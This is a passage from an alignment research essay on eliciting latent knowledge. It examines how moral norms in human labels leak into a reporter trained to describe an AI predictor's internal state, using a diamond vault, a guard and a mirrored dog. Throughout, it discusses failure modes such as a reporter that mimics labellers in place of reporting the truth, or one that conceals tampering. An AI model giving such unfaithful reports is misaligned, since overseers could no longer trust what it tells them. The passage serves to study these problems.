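We can check whether permission matters by adding it to their examples. Suppose someone takes the diamond from its pedestal at noon and leaves a glass copy. She could be a thief, or a jeweller cleaning the stone at the owner's request. The owner will feel very differently about the two cases, but in both, the object on camera looks like the diamond because somebody made it look that way. The reporter should therefore reject "It's the same diamond, and nothing has happened to it" in both cases. Similarly, if Alice had forbidden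 Bob to answer, he would still have said "Paris" because he knew it.

In these examples, the answer to a question that asks the reporter to choose between two specific histories doesn't depend on the norm. Christiano and colleagues mostly ask questions of this kind. They need to know whether the expected history is true, not what happened instead.

An open question such as "Why does the vault look untouched?" is riskier. The thief left a copy, the guard left the door open, and the camera was too far away for its images to distinguish glass from diamond. If any of these had been different, the vault might not have looked untouched. A reporter that gives only one reason has to choose among them, and people who judged the case of the missing pens chose the person who broke a rule. A reporter that learned from their answers might mention the guard if he had been ordered to shut the door and the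 camera if he hadn't.

"Did anything abnormal happen?" is also risky. Suppose a cleaner takes the diamond home every night, against the rules, and puts it back every morning. This is normal if the word means "usual", but not if it means "permitted". Labellers might give more weight to what is permitted, as people did with the pens, and a reporter trained on their answers would then classify the same habit as abnormal in this vault but normal in one where staff may borrow the diamond. "Has the diamond left the vault since noon yesterday?" avoids the problem because it doesn't use the word "abnormal".

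This gives developers a rough way to divide their questions. When the physical facts differ, as they do between a diamond and a fake, developers can find the difference by asking a specific question about those facts, whatever anybody's values are. They can also ask what the guard's orders were, even though the two sets of orders differ only in who is to blame. On the competence account, though, answers to specific questions about the door or the thief don't settle whether the guard "caused" the theft.

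### New situations

*Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, a short post based on conversations with the AI safety researchers Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, argues that even a seemingly unambiguous word like "diamond" depends on values once a situation is strange enough. ELK is attractive partly because it seems to avoid teaching an AI system what people value. The system learns people's concepts from questions such as "Is the diamond on the pedestal?", answers questions about its plans, and leaves people to judge the plans by their own values.

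But a plan may lead to situations in which the old concepts no longer fit. People then revise their concepts, and *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* claims that how they do so depends on their values. A dataset of objective questions leaves those values out by design. A system could therefore learn exactly how people use "diamond" today and still be unable to tell how they would use it in a very different situation. The disentangling argument makes a similar claim about "cruel", but the argument here also covers words that neither praise nor condemn.

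Flint, Robert Miles and colleagues developed the claim in 2022. In one of their examples, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably classify this pilot in several ways, and their choice depended on what the distinction was for. The newcomer belonged with the unlicensed pilots if the purpose was to satisfy the law, but with the licensed ones if it was to prevent crashes. Who held a licence was a plain fact, but it did not determine how to extend the distinction.

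### The iteration argument

Flint, Miles and colleagues tried to show that automatic methods for ELK would have to extend concepts like this. An ontology is the set of things and properties that someone uses to describe the world. What they call an automated ontology identifier is a method that finds human concepts inside a predictor, using only labels from an "easy set" of cases that people can answer perfectly. In the SmartVault, these might be the plans that use a single actuator. The method must meet two requirements:

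- **Safety:** the reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no". It may answer "no" when the truth is "yes".
- **Generalization:** the reporter correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

Without the first requirement, a reporter could guess, and without the second, it could memorise the labelled cases and answer "no" to everything else. A further assumption is that the predictor does some useful computation, so that a fairly simple function of its internal values would give a reporter that meets both requirements.

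The two requirements look modest, but together they allow a method to feed on its own results:

1. People label the easy set, and the method finds a reporter that says "yes" to some new case.
2. The safety requirement guarantees that this "yes" is correct, so developers can add the case to the easy set as if a person had labelled it.
3. They train another predictor, perhaps on different sensor data, and run the method on the larger set. It finds a reporter that says "yes" to a further case.
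4. They combine the reporters, answering "yes" whenever any of them does. Since none ever says "yes" wrongly, the combination doesn't either.
5. They repeat this for as long as they can find a predictor that does useful computation for the cases that remain.

If such a predictor always exists, the process can continue until it has covered every case. People could then start with simple plans that use one actuator and end with a perfect answer about the diamond in situations that nobody had imagined. Flint, Miles and colleagues find this not credible. The method would have to apply the word "diamond" to those situations as people would if they understood them, and this depends on people's values. But the labels answered only objective questions, so it is unclear where the information about values would come from.

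They take this as a reason to think no such method exists. They looked for a formal proof of impossibility but did not find one.

The argument has several gaps, some of which came up in the online discussion that followed. One is that progress in every round doesn't guarantee that the reporter will eventually cover every case. A commenter imagined a reporter that classifies Hungarian essays by whether they are about astrology, but works only on short essays. It could improve by ignoring one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Each round would solve new cases, but the process could continue forever without teaching the reporter anything about long essays. Flint, Miles and colleagues agreed that they might need a stronger requirement, such as solving a fixed share of the remaining cases in each round. If the share were 10%, fewer than a tenth of the original cases would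 be left after 22 rounds.

Perfect safety is also unrealistic, and a small risk of error in each round adds up. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding only correct labels, the chance that all 100 rounds do so is about 37%. The reply was that developers could train separate reporters on cameras, laser sensors and microphones, and accept a "yes" only when they all agree. If two reporters each gave a wrong "yes" in 1% of cases and their errors were independent, both would do so in 0.01% of cases.

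The reporters' errors may not be independent, though. People label the examples for all the reporters, so a moral judgment that affects the labels could affect every reporter in the same way. Adding a microphone would not help with a question such as whether the guard caused the theft.

Other commenters objected that repeating a process can't create information. Anything the hundredth reporter gets right must follow from the original labels, the predictors' data and the assumptions built into the method. Flint, Miles and colleagues accepted this, but it leaves open whether the method works, because nobody knows how much can be inferred from the original information. The hundred rounds might just be a slow way of working out what the first labels already implied.

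### The dog that starves

Flint, Miles and colleagues' best example came up in the discussion. An AI system performs robotic surgery on a pet dog, and one possible plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and animals can digest only the forms that fit their bodies. The mirrored dog would be in perfect condition but would starve because no food on Earth could sustain it. An owner who had never heard of left-handed and right-handed molecules would not understand why the dog died, even after an autopsy showed healthy organs.

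On the day after the surgery, the owner would not want the reporter to answer "yes" to "Is the dog healthy?", even though the question seems to have a clear answer. If the system mirrored the diamond in the vault, the reporter should still answer "yes" to "Is the diamond in the vault?", because mirroring changes nothing that people want from a diamond. Moving or rotating the dog, which are also simple geometric changes, would be harmless. Flint, Miles and colleagues think a system could tell which changes matter only if it knew what people value in dogs and diamonds.

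The physical consequences of a change don't by themselves determine whether the reporter should mention it. The mirrored dog starves while the mirrored diamond goes on as before, and a predictor that forecast the following weeks correctly would represent this difference. But turning the dog around also changes what happens next, because it may walk off in another direction. The reporter has to pick out starvation as the difference worth mentioning.

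An ordinary question would expose the plan. If the owner asked whether the dog could eat food from Earth, the reporter could answer "no" without making a value judgment, but the owner doesn't know to ask. A standard list of questions would help, and "Will the dog be alive in a month?" would be enough here. But that question would miss a change that took ten years to do harm, and a person has to decide what goes on the list.

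The appeal to history would help too. The owner expects the dog to look well because the vet removed a tumour and the wound healed. If a machine had instead rebuilt every molecule in the dog's body, a reporter that met the standard of narrow ELK should at least tell her that the dog looked well for a different reason. But it might have to give the same answer about a harmless new treatment she also didn't understand. She could refuse both and keep her dog away from every unfamiliar cure, or accept both and risk losing the dog.

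Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar danger for people. A slightly different atmosphere might drive people mad so gradually that an observer would never notice. They suggest keeping people in conditions like those they are adapted to, where possible, since an AI system can do this without understanding how a new atmosphere does harm. The same caution would rule out mirroring the dog. But this depends on how similarity is measured, and by everyday standards a mirrored dog is more like the original than a dog with a new haircut is.

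### Letting the reporter answer "ambiguous"

The most practical reply to Flint, Miles and colleagues was that a reporter doesn't need an answer for every case. It could answer the easy cases, solve some hard ones that have clear answers, and say "ambiguous" to the rest. A system that chooses plans could then look for one that gets a definite "yes". To make sure nobody burns in a volcano, it can choose a future in which everyone is clearly a person and clearly nowhere near a volcano, without needing to know exactly which arrangements of molecules count as a person.

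Another commenter thought that the argument widened its set of cases partway through. It starts with only cases where the question has an objective answer, which should exclude a diamond ground to dust. It later says that a method covering every case would be incredible, but this seems incredible mainly because the cases now include ones where "diamond" or "vault" has no clear meaning. Narrow ELK never included those, and without them, a reporter that eventually answers every remaining case is much less surprising.

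A third reply was that any set of labels safely covers some further cases, at least those that follow logically from the labelled ones. The iteration could spread through these cases and stop well before it reached anything as strange as a mirrored dog. This may be enough to address the worry about tampering, because there are probably many situations in which people can't tell whether the diamond is in the vault, even though it is clear what it would *mean* for it to be there.

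Flint, Miles and colleagues answer that a reporter must recognise when to stop answering, and that this also requires values. People have most reason to revise a concept when it no longer serves their goals, so a system needs detailed information about those goals to recognise when this happens. A useful reporter can't say "ambiguous" whenever it sees something new, because a diamond in a position that never appeared in training is new but harmless. The mirror-imaged dog illustrates the difficulty, since developers could write a special rule against mirror images but would then need another rule for the next strange case.

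This rejoinder works against a reporter that has to be both safe and useful, but it is weaker against one that only has to be safe. A reporter could refuse to answer questions about any plan that rearranges molecules, which requires no information about dogs. It would also refuse to answer questions about harmless plans, and developers who accepted this might lose out to competitors who didn't. Neither side estimates how much usefulness they would give up, which is an empirical question.

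One commenter suggested a finer rule, using the pilots as an example. Suppose every pilot in the training data is either both licensed and experienced or neither. A system could detect that the two features always occur together and decline to answer about a pilot who has only one of them. Under the same rule, if every guard who left the door open in training was also disobeying orders, the reporter could decline to say who caused the theft when a guard was told to leave it open. But the system would still need to select which features to track. The commenter pointed out that the unlicensed pilots in the data might also all be named John, Sarah or Kelly, and the system shouldn't decline to answer just because a new pilot has a different name.

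An answer of "ambiguous" is also more useful before an event than after it. A planner can avoid futures in which it is unclear whether people are safe, but an insurer who asks whether the guard caused last night's theft is asking about something that has already happened. If the reporter's answer is "ambiguous", she still has to decide whether to pay, and she will need to know what the guard did and what his orders were.

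The opposing argument also has a weak premise. Flint, Miles and colleagues ask how a method could learn about values from labels that contain no information about them, but the experiments on causes, side effects and dress codes suggest that labels for objective-sounding questions often do contain some. These labels are a possible source of information about values, but a poor one, because a network trained on whether skirts are short may learn something about what people accept in an office but nothing about what they want for a dog.

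## Splitting a value-laden question into smaller ones: the guard who left the vault open

How far labels push a norm into a reporter depends on which scenes people label. Suppose they label 100 thefts from vaults like the SmartVault. In every one, the thief came through a door that the guard had left open, and a shut door would have stopped him. In 60 cases, a rule forbade the guard to leave the door open, and people say that the guard caused the theft. In the other 40, the guard had permission, and they say that he didn't. (The numbers are invented, and real labellers would never agree so neatly.)

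### What a hundred labels teach

A reporter that tracks only whether the theft depended on the open door has the same information in all 100 cases, so it has to give the same answer each time. If it always answers "yes", it makes 40 errors, and if it always answers "no", it makes 60. A reporter that also checks the rule makes no errors, and neither does a human simulator, since it gives whatever answer the labellers would give.

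Expressing doubt doesn't rescue the reporter that ignores the rule. Its best option is to give "yes" a probability of 60% every time. Developers commonly use a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The average loss per case is then:

−0.6 ln(0.6) − 0.4 ln(0.4) ≈ 0.67

A reporter that checks the rule can have a loss close to zero. A training method that penalised complicated reporters might still favour the one that ignores the rule, but only if there were few labels. Ignoring the rule adds about 67 to the total loss over 100 cases and about 6,700 over 10,000, while a reporter needs only one mechanism for checking the rule, however many cases there are.

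Christiano and colleagues devote an appendix to errors in the labels, which favour the human simulator if they are systematic. They mostly set the issue aside, partly because training could produce a simulator even from perfect labels, and partly because they see promising ways to remove or tolerate a few mistakes. Training can tolerate a higher error rate if the reporter learns from fewer examples. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, they think training can cope with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000.

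On the bias account, the right answer depends only on facts that all 100 cases share, so at least 40% of the guard labels are wrong. That is 4,000 times the error rate in their example. On the competence account, none of the labels is wrong, but training rewards the same reporters under both accounts.

If the rule had forbidden an open door in all 100 cases, the labels could not have shown whether the reporter checked it.

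The original 100 cases have a similar gap, which is easier to miss:

| | Rule forbids an open door | Rule allows an open door |
|---|---|---|
| Theft depended on the door | 60 cases, all "yes" | 40 cases, all "no" |
| Thief came through the roof | No cases | No cases |

A reporter that answers "yes" whenever the guard broke the rule, without checking how the thief got in, also makes no errors. Asked whether a disobedient guard caused a theft through the roof, it would still answer "yes." Developers need scenes in all four cells to find out whether the reporter has learned about dependence, the rule, or both.

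A random sample of thefts may include none in which the guard had permission. If guards had permission in only 2% of thefts, a sample of 100 would miss these cases about 13% of the time. If it included one or two, they might look like labelling mistakes. Developers who discarded unusually influential examples, as Christiano and colleagues suggest, would then lose the only evidence that people's answers depend on the rule. Checking the labels wouldn't change them, because a careful labeller would still answer "no". It is safer to write scenes in pairs that differ only in the rule.

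### A more forgiving loss

When training rewards exact imitation, the reporter has to copy even the arbitrary parts of people's answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a more forgiving loss. To score an answer A, the developers generate an alternative answer, A′. A gets a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a reporter ignores the rule and answers "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether a guard who had permission caused the theft. A trainer who is sure that an obedient guard can't have caused the theft gives "yes" a loss of 1, while one who thinks he caused it in a sense gives it a loss of 0. If trainers are sure in only 10 of the 40 cases, the reporter's total loss falls from 40 to 10. The reporter that checks the rule still has a loss of 0, because it always gives the answer trainers prefer. The forgiving loss therefore shrinks the advantage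 of checking the rule but can't reverse it.

The forgiving loss makes a bigger difference to an itemised report, which exact imitation would count as wrong in all 100 cases because it matches neither "yes" nor "no". The forgiving loss counts it as wrong only if the one-word answer is clearly better. A trainer who thinks the guard caused the theft has little reason to prefer a bare "yes" to a report that states the rule and reaches the same conclusion. But a bare "yes" also gets a loss of 0 from this trainer, so the loss doesn't yet encourage itemising. Developers could break the tie by telling trainers to rate a verdict that states its standard above the same verdict without one.

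A reporter could escape a penalty by answering vaguely. Christiano and colleagues point out that few probabilistic predictions are unambiguously worse than an alternative. If the diamond stays in the room, it is not clear that giving it a 10% chance of staying was a worse prediction than giving it 90%. They would avoid this problem by asking the reporter about one definite outcome at a time. "Several factors contributed to the theft" would be hard to penalize for much the same reason, and a similar remedy is to ask a specific question about each factor and label each answer separately.

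### Interpretations that make the labels true

Suppose developers could guarantee that training never produces a human simulator. The reporter would then have to match words to parts of the predictor's internal state and accurately report what it found there. The norm could still affect its answers by influencing which part it matches with "caused".

The argument comes from mathematical logic, where an interpretation assigns a meaning to each word, so a sentence can be true under one interpretation and false under another. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in standard first-order logic is true under some interpretation. Training on labels rewards a translator for finding an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes the labels true, and a large network has a great many candidates. All the corrections come from the labellers, whereas speakers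 of both languages can object to a bad translation between two human languages.

All 100 labels are true if "caused" means that the theft depended on the door and a rule forbade leaving it open. They are also true if it means that the manager later dismissed the guard, provided this happened in exactly those 60 cases. On the bias account, the correct interpretation is only that the theft depended on the door, and this makes 40 labels false. Training would therefore favour either of the other two interpretations over the correct one. The resulting translator would be honest in a thin sense, since it would accurately report whether the condition it had learned held.

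More labels would eventually rule out the dismissals as the basis for the reporter's answers, because some managers forgive guards and others dismiss them for no reason. More labels wouldn't exclude the rule, because people's answers do follow it. One possible remedy is to supplement people's verdicts about thefts with findings about the predictor from interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a neural network represent, and train the reporter on both. The researchers might confirm that one part of the network tracks whether the theft depended on the door, without deciding whether that amounts to causing it. The reporter would still learn the researchers' systematic mistakes.

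### The guard, itemised

An itemised report about one of these thefts could answer four questions. The table gives the answers for two cases that differ only in the rule:

| Question | Open door forbidden | Open door allowed |
|---|---|---|
| What depended on the door? | The thief came in through the open door at 2:10. A shut door would have stopped him. | The thief came in through the open door at 2:10. A shut door would have stopped him. |
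| What did the guard know? | At 1:50, a colleague told the guard that a stranger had been trying the handles. The guard replied, "I finish at two." | At 1:50, a colleague told the guard that a stranger had been trying the handles. The guard replied, "I finish at two." |
| Which rule applied? | The site's instructions tell guards to shut the door when they leave. | The site's instructions tell guards to leave the door open for the cleaners. |
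| What follows under that rule? | The guard broke the instructions. People who judge causes by them usually say that he caused the theft. | The guard followed the instructions. People who judge causes by them usually say that he did not cause the theft. |

The repetition in the first two rows gives developers a test that needs no human labels. If only the rule differs between two scenes, the answers to the first two questions should be the same. If the reporter mentions the colleague's warning only when the guard broke a rule, the rule is affecting answers that are supposed to be descriptive. The test can't detect a reporter that is wrong about both scenes in the same way, such as a human simulator whose labellers never heard about the warning.

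Separate labels for each question would also avoid the 40 errors. The answer to the first question is the same in all 100 cases, the answer to the third differs between the 60 and the 40, and combining the answers as "dependence plus a broken rule" reproduces every verdict. Real verdicts may not fit a rule so neatly. With the dress codes, factual labels failed to predict what people would call a violation. Developers should therefore test the combining rule on verdicts that they didn't use to write it.

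The last row also holds only for the rule it names. Some readers will think that anyone who hears about a stranger trying the handles should shut the door, whatever the instructions say, so they might blame even the guard who had permission. The report therefore needs room for a second standard, though this isn't a fault in the first three rows.

### The smaller questions shift too

The question in the second row is about what the guard *knew*, but the answer describes a warning and a reply instead of using that word. This is because people's use of "knew" also depends on norms. If people's use of every word that might replace "caused" depends on norms too, then splitting the question only moves the norm into the smaller questions, and splitting those moves it again.

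James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter found the effect on "knew" in 2010, using the stories about the chairman. They asked readers whether he knew that the program would harm (or help) the environment. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average answer was 2.25 for harm and 0.91 for help, although the vice-president had told him equally plainly in both stories. Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues combined the later studies in *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (2022) and found that the effect is robust but varies a lot in size, depending partly on the kind of norm and partly on whether the question concerns the person who acted or someone else. The effect didn't depend on whether the story gave the side effect a low probability, which counts against the idea that readers just guess different odds in the two stories.

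People don't seem to abandon the pattern when they think harder. *Does reflection reduce the epistemic side‐effect effect?* (2026) describes three attempts to reduce mistakes. Participants saw the harm and help stories together, took a test of reflective thinking, or read an explanation of the effect. The effect persisted each time. Participants who changed their minds mostly did so about the *help* story, which counts against the view that the mistake is to attribute too much knowledge when the outcome is bad. With the green cap and the festival fire, by contrast, seeing two versions side by side removed nearly all of the rule's effect on causal ratings. A developer therefore can't assume that side-by-side comparison will remove the influence of value judgments from labels for every word.

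Moral judgments also affect whether people say "allowed", as in "The guard allowed the thief to get in", though the word seems more cautious than "caused". Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Moral appraisals affect doing/allowing judgments*, found that people are more likely to describe bad behaviour as doing something than as allowing it. In one of their stories, which Knobe recounts, an unconscious homeless man will die within two weeks even with a respirator. Dr Bennett disconnects it, and the man dies. In one version, the doctor thinks that the man deserves to die with dignity, and in the other, that a "bum" is wasting his time. The doctor does the same thing and wants the same result in both, but people tended to say that the compassionate doctor *allowed* the man's life to end and that the contemptuous one *ended* it. Even among readers of the compassionate version, those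 who thought euthanasia wrong were less likely to choose "allowed".

Opinions about abortion have a similar effect. In another story, a doctor tells Sarah, who is in early pregnancy, that the fetus lacks vitamin B6 and will die unless she changes her diet. People with more pro-life views were more inclined to say that Sarah *made* the fetus die than that she *allowed* it to die, and that she made the level of vitamin B6 fall. The choice between "made" and "allowed" turns even a question about vitamin levels into a question about Sarah's conduct.

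Using expert labellers wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *How do people use ‘killing’, ‘letting die’ and related bioethical concepts?* (2020) compared how 184 medical students and professionals and 122 laypeople described what physicians did in end-of-life cases. Whether the patient had consented strongly affected whether both groups spoke of "ending" a life or "allowing" it to end. Whether the physician actively did something had a weaker effect, and only on the laypeople, so the people with medical training relied more exclusively on consent, a moral consideration.

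Part of the trouble with "allowed" may be that the usual choice has too few options. Philosophers disagree about someone who removes a rock that would have stopped a runaway cart. Some say that he does harm, and others that he merely allows it. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland, in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm*, present experiments in support of a third description, that he *enables* the harm. On the account that Barry and Øverland had proposed earlier, two factors separate the three descriptions:

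| What John does | Is his action relevant? | Does a complete causal process link it to the injury? | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cart | Yes | Yes | Doing |
| Removes the rock | Yes | No | Enabling |
| Leaves a rock where it is instead of blocking the cart | No | No | Allowing |

On this account, a guard who opens the door and walks away enables the theft, while one who finds it open and walks past allows it. Neither factor involves fault. But when people decided who owed the victim compensation, they treated enabling more like doing if the person was culpable and more like allowing if he was innocent. This is encouraging for itemised reports, because it keeps the kind of involvement separate from the moral judgment about it. However, the experiments don't show that labellers would keep using "enabled" consistently if a rule changed, so a reporter should state who opened the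 door and when.

### "Forced", and a rewording that doesn't help

The guard might reply that his supervisor forced him to leave the door open. Phillips and Knobe, in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions about Freedom*, tested "forced" on visitors to a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina. In their first study, a storm will sink a ship unless the captain makes it lighter. He throws overboard either his wife's expensive cargo or his wife. In the other two studies, a hospital requires doctors to follow the orders of the chief of surgery, who orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. The doctor dislikes the patient but knows that the drug will cure her, or likes the patient but knows that it will kill her. He prescribes it in both versions. People rated their agreement with one of these statements from 1 to 7:

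| Statement | Neutral or good act | Bad act |
|---|---|---|
| The captain "was forced" to throw it (or her) overboard | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| The doctor "was forced" to prescribe the drug | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor "did not really have the option" of not prescribing it | 5.5 | 2.9 |

The last row shows the regress most clearly. Whether someone was forced seems to depend on whether he had other options, so a developer might replace the question about force with one about options. The new question sounds more basic, but its gap is 2.6 points, compared with 2.0 for "forced". (Different people answered the two questions, so the increase may be chance.)

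These stories also differ by more than a norm. Readers may assume that a hospital would never punish a doctor for refusing to kill a patient, or that a captain could find something other than his wife to throw overboard. These factual assumptions would make different answers reasonable even if "forced" were purely descriptive. Later experiments are harder to explain this way, because people agreed that one person forced another to do something immoral but denied that the second person was forced to do it.

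A reporter could say that the guard's supervisor ordered him to leave the door open, that the last guard who refused such an order lost his job, and that nothing prevented this guard from pulling the handle. A user can then decide whether an order backed by the threat of dismissal counts as force.

### "Harmed" and the choice of a baseline

Did the guard harm the owner? Two groups have tried to define harm precisely enough for a computer to apply the definition, and both definitions compare what happened with an alternative. A definition has to specify which alternative counts, because a person can be worse off than she might have been without anyone having harmed her. If a stranger doesn't give me a diamond, for example, I am worse off than if he had, but he hasn't harmed me.

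In *Counterfactual Harm* (2022), Jonathan Richens and colleagues compare the action with a default action. In simplified form, if U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected, then:

harm = max(0, U(outcome under the default action) − U(actual outcome))

If the result under the default is uncertain, the definition averages over the possible results, weighting each by its probability given everything that did happen. Suppose keeping the diamond is worth 100 to the owner and losing it is worth 0. If the default is to shut the door, and a shut door would certainly have stopped the thief, the harm is 100. If it would have stopped him with 80% probability, the harm is 80. If the default is to leave the door open, the guard did what the default requires, so the harm is 0.

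In *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern define harm using a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have. If the owner's default is to have her diamond, then the guard harmed her even if he had permission to leave the door open, because the theft left her below that default and shutting the door would have prevented it. Under the definition from Richens and colleagues, with the permitted action as the default, he didn't harm her, even though the facts about the door and the thief are the same.

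A baseline can be a norm, such as what the instructions required, or a description, such as what guards usually do or what the owner had at noon. The formulas work equally well with either. But ordinary speakers don't seem to stick to one baseline. A patient with a fatal disease may be worse off in the evening than at noon, yet nobody would say that the doctor who slowed the disease had harmed her. So which baseline matches what people call harm may depend on what they think someone was entitled to or ought to have done, just as the choice between kinds of normality did for "caused".

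"Harmed" is nevertheless one of the easier words to split, because the report can state the comparison: "With the door shut, the owner would still have the diamond. With the door open, as the instructions required, she lost it." The value question that remains is how much the diamond matters to her, which is at least a fact about the owner and not about the labellers.

### Where the splitting can stop

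Knobe writes that an effect of moral considerations turns up "just about everywhere one looks", and lists experiments on happiness, valuing and naturalness as well as knowledge and freedom. These experiments don't rule out splitting a question into smaller ones that people answer without moral judgment. Psychologists look where they expect to find an effect, and nearly all the words on the list describe people's minds, choices or responsibility. The list doesn't include clock times or the width of a gap, so it doesn't show that a broken rule changes what people say about whether the thief arrived at 2:10.

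*Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* extends an idea from the pen story, that norms affect which alternatives people consider relevant, to intention, freedom and allowing. If this explanation is right, the effect should fade when a question names the alternative. "Did the doctor have another option?" leaves the reader to choose the alternatives, and the reader may not think of letting a patient stay ill as a real option. "If the doctor had refused, would the patient have received the drug?" specifies that alternative. A good sub-question would therefore specify the change and the result it asks about, as the first row of the guard's report does when it mentions a shut door and whether the thief would have got in.

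Pairs of scenes that differ only in the rule can also show whether a sub-question is safe to leave unsplit. Suppose developers run a trained reporter on 300 pairs, and its answer to one sub-question never changes. By a standard statistical approximation, they can be 95% confident that it changes in less than 3/300, or 1%, of such pairs. With four sub-questions, up to 4% of reports might still contain an answer that changes with the rule. Showing that the rate for one sub-question is below 1 in 10,000, the error rate in Christiano and colleagues' example, would take about 30,000 pairs without a change.

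Most users won't need wording that is perfectly free of norms. An insurer can rely on an item that shifts slightly with the rule if the shift is too small to affect any payment. The splitting can stop when the remaining shifts no longer matter to the decision. The stopping point therefore depends on the user's purposes, and an item that is good enough for an insurer may not be good enough for a criminal court.

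### Who chooses the questions?

Four true, neutral answers can still mislead if someone chose the questions to blame the guard. The theft also depended on the owner, who had sold the second lock, and on the manager, who had cancelled the night patrol. A report that leaves them out makes the guard look like the only person involved.

The reporter could choose the questions itself, but if it learned from people's preferences, its choice could depend on the norm, just as its answer to an open "why" question could. Every sentence would still be true, so developers would not find the problem by testing individual answers. They would have to compare whole reports, including the order of the items and what each report leaves out.

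A fixed list of questions is easier to check. For every theft, the reporter might take each person who had access to the vault and say whether each of several listed changes to that person's behaviour would have stopped the thief. The developers would write the list before they knew whom the answers would implicate. It would still reflect their idea of what matters, and it would miss whatever they hadn't thought of, as a list of questions about a pet's health could miss that the dog had been mirror-imaged. With 20 people and 5 possible changes for each, the reporter would also have to answer 100 questions about a single theft.

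People with opposing interests could fill some of the gaps. The guard's lawyer would ask about the patrol, the manager's lawyer would ask about the warning at 1:50, and the reporter would answer both from the same internal state. This works only if each side has the resources to keep asking and knows enough to ask good questions. A guard without a lawyer would depend on the fixed list.

### When the user wants the ordinary word

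An itemised report has drawbacks even when every item is correct. A manager who reviews 500 incidents a month can't read four rows on each, and she may want to know who caused a theft to decide what to change. The word "caused" combines the dependence, the rule and a judgment about which of them matters here. If she has to combine the items herself, she may do it less consistently than the labellers did.

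The reporter can often give the user a yes or no and still name the standard it applied. "By the site's instructions, yes" is hardly longer than "yes". The reporter could leave out the standard when every standard the user might reasonably apply gives the same answer. If the guard broke the instructions, the fire regulations and his own promise to the owner, a plain "yes" conceals little. The reporter would expand its answer only when the standards disagreed, as they do when the instructions require a shut door and the fire regulations require an open one. Somebody still has to list the standards a user might reasonably apply, but the user can at least see that list and add to it.

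Contracts and laws sometimes set the standard in advance. If the owner's insurance policy defines "caused" as "would not have happened without", the first row of the report answers the question, and the obedient guard caused the theft just as the disobedient one did. If the policy leaves the word undefined, the insurer needs to know how a court would read it. The reporter might be able to predict this from past judgments, and it should present the answer as a prediction about judges, separate from its findings about the door.
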